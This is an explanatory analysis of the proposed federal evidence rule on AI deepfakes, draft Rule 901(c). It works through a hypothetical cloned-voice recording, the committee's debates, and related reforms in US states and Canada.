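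The draft would also help some parties offering evidence, because an unsupported claim that the evidence is fake would not start an inquiry. In Matter of M.S., New York's highest court rejected videos partly because someone with technical skills had held them. Judge Singas quoted the federal draft in her dissent as a better approach, according to extracts reprinted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. Under the draft, those skills alone probably would not have raised the standard for authentication.

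### One voice recording under both rules

Suppose a builder sues a homeowner from another state for $120,000. He offers a fifty-second recording of a telephone call in which she seems to agree to pay for extra work. She says that she never made the call and that someone cloned her voice. The builder's office manager, who has spoken to her about a dozen times, testifies that the voice is hers. (Words that form a contract are not hearsay, so the stricter cases on who made a confession would not help the homeowner.)

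| | Present rule | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the homeowner will present evidence of fakery | The evidence rules do not require it | Normally required before trial |
| Effect of her lawyer saying "it's a deepfake" | None on admission | None on admission |
| Effect of strong evidence of cloning | The builder still needs only enough for a reasonable jury | The builder must persuade the judge |
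| Office manager's recognition of the voice | Normally enough | Normally not enough by itself |
| Jury's role if the judge admits the recording | Decides whether it is genuine | The same |

Suppose the homeowner produces telephone records that show no such call, and proof that the builder subscribed to a voice-cloning service that month. A reasonable jury could find that AI made the recording, so the builder has to persuade the judge that it is authentic.

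After hearing her evidence, the judge puts the chance that the recording is genuine at 35%. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners were only about 1.2 times as likely to recognise a speaker in a real recording as in a clone. If the office manager is no better than those listeners, who did not know the speakers, her testimony raises the chance to about 39%. The judge would exclude the recording under the draft, but would probably admit it under the present rule because a reasonable juror could believe her.

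The builder might still get the recording admitted with better evidence. Suppose he has an email that the homeowner sent the next morning about "the extra work we discussed", and that such an email is five times as likely to exist if the call was real. The chance that it was real then rises to about 76%, and the judge admits the recording.

Under the draft note, too, the office manager's testimony would ordinarily not be enough, because a witness with knowledge "may well think that the item is genuine" when it is a deepfake. That is a good reason to discount someone who only recognises a voice, but a weaker reason to discount someone who was in the room during the call and remembers what the two people said, because a clone can't make her remember a call that never happened. The note calls both a "witness with knowledge", so a judge who followed it too literally could exclude a genuine recording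 despite good testimony.

The closest real case is Burnley v. Valentin, in which a federal court accepted a recorded telephone call because a witness knew the defendant's voice. Capra told the committee in May that the draft would have changed the result, but that depends on what the defendant could have shown. Capra's memorandum describes a denial and a claim that the recording was fake. If the defendant could show nothing more, the challenge might not have passed the second stage.

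### What an opponent could point to

In September 2026 Capra proposed adding a list to the note of facts that could support the opponent's showing. Brinsa gives all eight:

- missing or anomalous metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression artefacts
- no original file, when the proponent offers a copy made from it
- gaps in the chain of custody that gave someone a chance to tamper
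- glitches in the sound or its synchronisation with the picture
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools
- independent evidence that contradicts the item

A person could see or hear at most two of these, the compression artefacts and the sound glitches, and nobody has to say whether a face looks real. The list is therefore fairly consistent with the experimental results.

Some facts on the list are much stronger evidence than others. Messaging apps often strip metadata from genuine recordings, so a judge who treated missing metadata as enough to open an inquiry would open one for a large share of forwarded clips. If 80% of fakes and 60% of genuine recordings lacked metadata, a fake would be only 1.3 times as likely as a genuine recording to lack it. Use of AI tools is also weak evidence unless the tool could have made the disputed item. A subscription to a voice-cloning service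 is relevant when a voice is alleged to be cloned, but an account with a chatbot that only writes text is not.

Independent evidence that contradicts the recording, such as the homeowner's telephone records, can be much stronger, and it works even against a fake with no flaws. But she needs access to that evidence, and most of the other facts concern files or devices that the builder holds. In a civil case she can normally demand the phone during discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Criminal defendants have narrower rights, and the court in United States v. Martinez refused to let one inspect the original wiretap equipment. The draft does not create any new right to inspect evidence.

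### The opponent who can't find a flaw

Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked in May how an opponent could make the first showing if good deepfakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but replied that an opponent might still point to where an item came from on a device, or how it was placed among other, genuine items, according to the minutes that Furman attached to his report.

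Furman thought a defendant might meet the requirement fairly easily, for example with a sworn statement that he is not the person in the video. Capra replied only that the judge would have to find such evidence sufficient. The draft's effect depends heavily on how much evidence is sufficient, which it doesn't specify.

As an invented example, suppose opponents challenge 100 recordings, 14 of which are fake. If a sworn denial is enough to trigger an inquiry and every opponent swears one, judges must hold 100 inquiries, 86 of them into genuine recordings. Suppose instead that judges require independent evidence, and that half of the opponents challenging fakes have some, as do 5% of the others. Judges then hold only about 11 inquiries, but seven fakes are still judged under the present standard. The fakes that escape inquiry would probably include many of the most convincing ones.

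In a civil case, a sworn denial from someone with first-hand knowledge seems the better test. It may be the only evidence an honest person has that their voice was cloned, and anyone who lies in one risks prosecution for perjury. A sworn denial would be less useful to an insurer that doubts a photograph of a flood but has no first-hand knowledge of the event. A criminal defendant may also be unwilling to swear to anything before trial.

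### Delay, cost and tactical challenges

Shapiro also feared that the rule would encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. If a defendant raised such a claim at the last minute, the government would have to stop the trial to find an expert. Capra answered that the government would have to meet only the present standard until the defendant made the required showing.

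His answer is good if judges demand real evidence at that stage, but much weaker if an affidavit is enough. Accepting an affidavit protects victims of flawless fakes, but it also makes tactical challenges easier.

The notice requirement is meant to prevent surprises, but it may do little to prevent them in criminal cases. Shapiro predicted that judges would routinely excuse defendants from it, and Furman agreed that courts don't always enforce notice as strictly against defendants as against the government. Another member thought courts could resolve the objections through motions before trial, even in criminal cases.

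The draft could also lead a judge to exclude a genuine recording. Suppose a tenant has a real voicemail in which her landlord threatens her. Once the burden shifts, she may have to rebut his evidence that it is fake when she can't afford an expert. She may still have inexpensive proof, such as the phone itself or a message she sent a friend that evening. If she has replaced the phone and told nobody, the judge may exclude the voicemail because she can't show where it came from.

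A criminal defendant may have even more to lose. Suppose he offers a video that would clear him, and the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that it is genuine. A jury that agreed would have to acquit him, but the draft would keep the video from the jury if the prosecution had made the first showing. The draft makes no exception for defendants, although the constitutional right to present a defence might limit a court's power to exclude such evidence.

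One committee member worried about the reverse problem, in which a defendant surprises prosecutors at trial with a fabricated video of a cooperating witness. Capra pointed out that the draft would give the government more protection against such a video than it has now.

### Whether judges would decide better

According to Capra, the draft would give these decisions to judges, "repeat players" who gain experience, while most jurors hear a single trial. Shapiro doubted that this would help if fakes are so difficult to detect.

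Experience with deepfakes would help judges detect them only if they learned when they had been wrong, and a judge who admits a successful fake usually never finds out. The Montreal participants, who assessed photographs without feedback, were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Judges could more easily learn what to ask for, and doing so doesn't require them to hear whether a recording is fake. After several disputes over voicemails, a judge would know to ask for the carrier's records and the original phone.

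The case for the draft is therefore strongest if the judge holds a hearing at which the parties present evidence about where the recording came from. If the judge only watches the clip in chambers, the higher standard mostly replaces the jury's impressions with the judge's.

### Other kinds of forgery

The draft applies only to generative AI, which it defines, in short, as a computer system that imitates the structure of its input data to create synthetic content. Capra's reason for this limit is that other fakes are much easier to detect. Delfino had argued for the same limit in her revised proposal of April 2025. She feared that a rule about all AI would also cover harmless tools, such as a filter that sharpens security footage.

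The draft would not apply if the builder made the recording by cutting together words from the homeowner's real voicemails, because that takes only ordinary editing software. She can't know whether he did that or used generative AI, and either method would deceive the jury equally well. Limiting the rule to generative AI may not exempt every harmless edit either, since some programs that sharpen a blurred face use it to invent the missing detail.

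Furman suggested that the committee could cover all claims of fakery, which would also remove the need to define generative AI. Capra objected that this would change settled law in many areas, including the authentication of social media posts. For human detection, Furman's suggestion makes more sense, because jurors' difficulty in spotting a fake depends on how convincing it is, not on the software used to make it. But it would extend a burdensome procedure to ordinary disputes about signatures and screenshots, which courts have long experience handling.

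### Whether to wait for more cases

Several members thought the draft was premature. Only 15 of the 931 judges in the federal survey had seen a deepfake challenge, and anyone who knowingly offers fabricated evidence commits a crime. One member said that forgeries have always been hard to detect and that trial judges have ample experience with them.

Furman accepted that courts have handled forgery well, but thought AI deepfakes were different because they are easy to make, hard to detect, and unusually powerful when jurors can see or hear them. The federal defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft for comment before the problem arrived.

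Cheng expects jurors to adjust their trust in recordings without a new rule. In his April memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra replied that deepfakes would fool jurors for a long time before that happened, and that general distrust of videos would presumably apply equally to deepfakes and genuine videos. The second reply is stronger because it would still be true after jurors had adjusted.

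The small number of challenges is a weaker objection than it seems. If opponents rarely raise deepfakes, courts will rarely use the rule, and it will burden them little. The objection is stronger if the rule leads to more challenges, as Shapiro fears, but nobody has evidence on whether it would.

### Rules 707 and 104

Proposed Rule 707 would require a party that openly presents evidence as the product of AI, such as a facial recognition match reported by an officer who only ran the software, to show that the system is reliable. Someone who submits a deepfake says that a camera or phone recorded it, so the rule would not apply. Even if the other side proved that AI had made a video of a punch, the video would not be the kind of expert conclusion that the rule regulates.

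Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, three supported Rule 707 without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee then rewrote the rule to cover only AI and to require notice and, ordinarily, an expert. In May it decided not to publish the new version yet. Five commenters also asked for a rule on deepfakes. One of them, the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, warned that somebody could insert an innocent suspect into crime scene footage.

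The amendment to Rule 104 would barely change how judge and jury divide decisions about recordings, because its preponderance standard applies "unless otherwise provided in these rules", and Rule 901(a) sets a different standard for authentication.

But it would make Rule 901(a) more important. Suppose no reasonable juror could put the chance that a clip is genuine above 30%. The clip might still pass the new Rule 104(b), which would require that a jury could find it has any tendency to make an important fact more or less likely. Rule 901(a) would keep the clip out, because no reasonable juror could find it more likely than not genuine.

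### Reforms outside the federal drafts

Wang and colleagues, whose abstract appeared on Legal Theory Blog, would have the judge decide once a challenger gives a specific, articulable basis for suspicion. This sounds less demanding than the draft. American police need "specific and articulable facts" to stop someone briefly on the street, which is less than they need for an arrest. The homeowner might meet the standard before obtaining any records, by explaining that she was on a flight at the time of the supposed call.

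The proposal doesn't assume that people can recognise a fake or know when their own judgement is poor, so it relies on routine technical checks and expert help. This reliance is its main weakness at present, because detectors do badly on new generators and somebody has to pay for the experts. A lower threshold would also mean more inquiries into genuine recordings.

Judges don't need a new rule to ask better questions. A guide from the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute advises them to ask where a piece of evidence came from, who had access to it, whether anyone has altered it and what corroborates it. A small claims judge could ask all four questions in a few minutes.

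Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. A lawyer can ask a client for the original phone long before trial, when authenticity is easier to check. But the duty doesn't apply to people who represent themselves, like the plaintiffs in the Mendones case, and a client who lies well may still deceive a careful lawyer. Policymakers in New York, California and Texas are also working on deepfake evidence, according to material reprinted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

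In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council released updated guidance on AI and digital evidence for federally appointed judges (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The guidance is not binding and creates no new law, according to Lee. It advises judges not to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists, but not to dismiss the claim either, and to decide it on the rest of the evidence.

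The guidance leaves a low threshold in place. The Canada Evidence Act requires evidence "capable of supporting" a finding that an electronic document is what it purports to be, which closely resembles Rule 901(a). A judge who follows the guidance may give a doubtful recording little weight. This works best when the judge also decides the facts, because a jury may not have read or followed the guidance.

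The University of Colorado Boulder report recommends national standards and training for judges and jurors. Training depends on people being able to learn to judge recordings better, and the experiments only partly support this, because some lessons mainly made people more suspicious. Standards that required police and courts to keep original files would help even if people got no better at judging recordings.

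### Where the federal draft stands

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has postponed a decision more than once. In May 2025 it recommended Rule 707 for public comment, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), but kept Rule 901(c) in reserve. The title of UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* describes that choice. In November 2025 the committee approved the survey of federal judges.

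On 7 May 2026 the members disagreed so much that Furman proposed hearing from technical experts and trial lawyers before going further. The Justice Department opposed publishing the draft, although the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring a similar standard. The department was preparing its own survey of administrative law judges, who decide matters such as benefit claims and often hear from people without lawyers.

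Keeping a draft in reserve saves less time than it might seem. Even if the committee had published it in the summer of 2026, it could not have taken effect before 1 December 2028, because it would still have needed public comment, approval by the judiciary's governing bodies and the Supreme Court, and time for Congress to object. A year's delay moves the earliest date to December 2029, and developers will keep improving their generators in the meantime.

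Before the October meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that lobbies on court rules, wrote to the committee asking it to examine whether the drafts were necessary and workable. In the letter, described in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the group also asked how lawyers could test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The committee heard its panel on deepfakes on 15 October, when Rule 901(c) was still a working draft.

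Since then, a new rule has looked unlikely to come soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, and attributes the impasse to the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. For now, a federal judge hearing the homeowner's case would apply Rule 901(a), and the office manager's word would normally be enough to put the recording before the jury.
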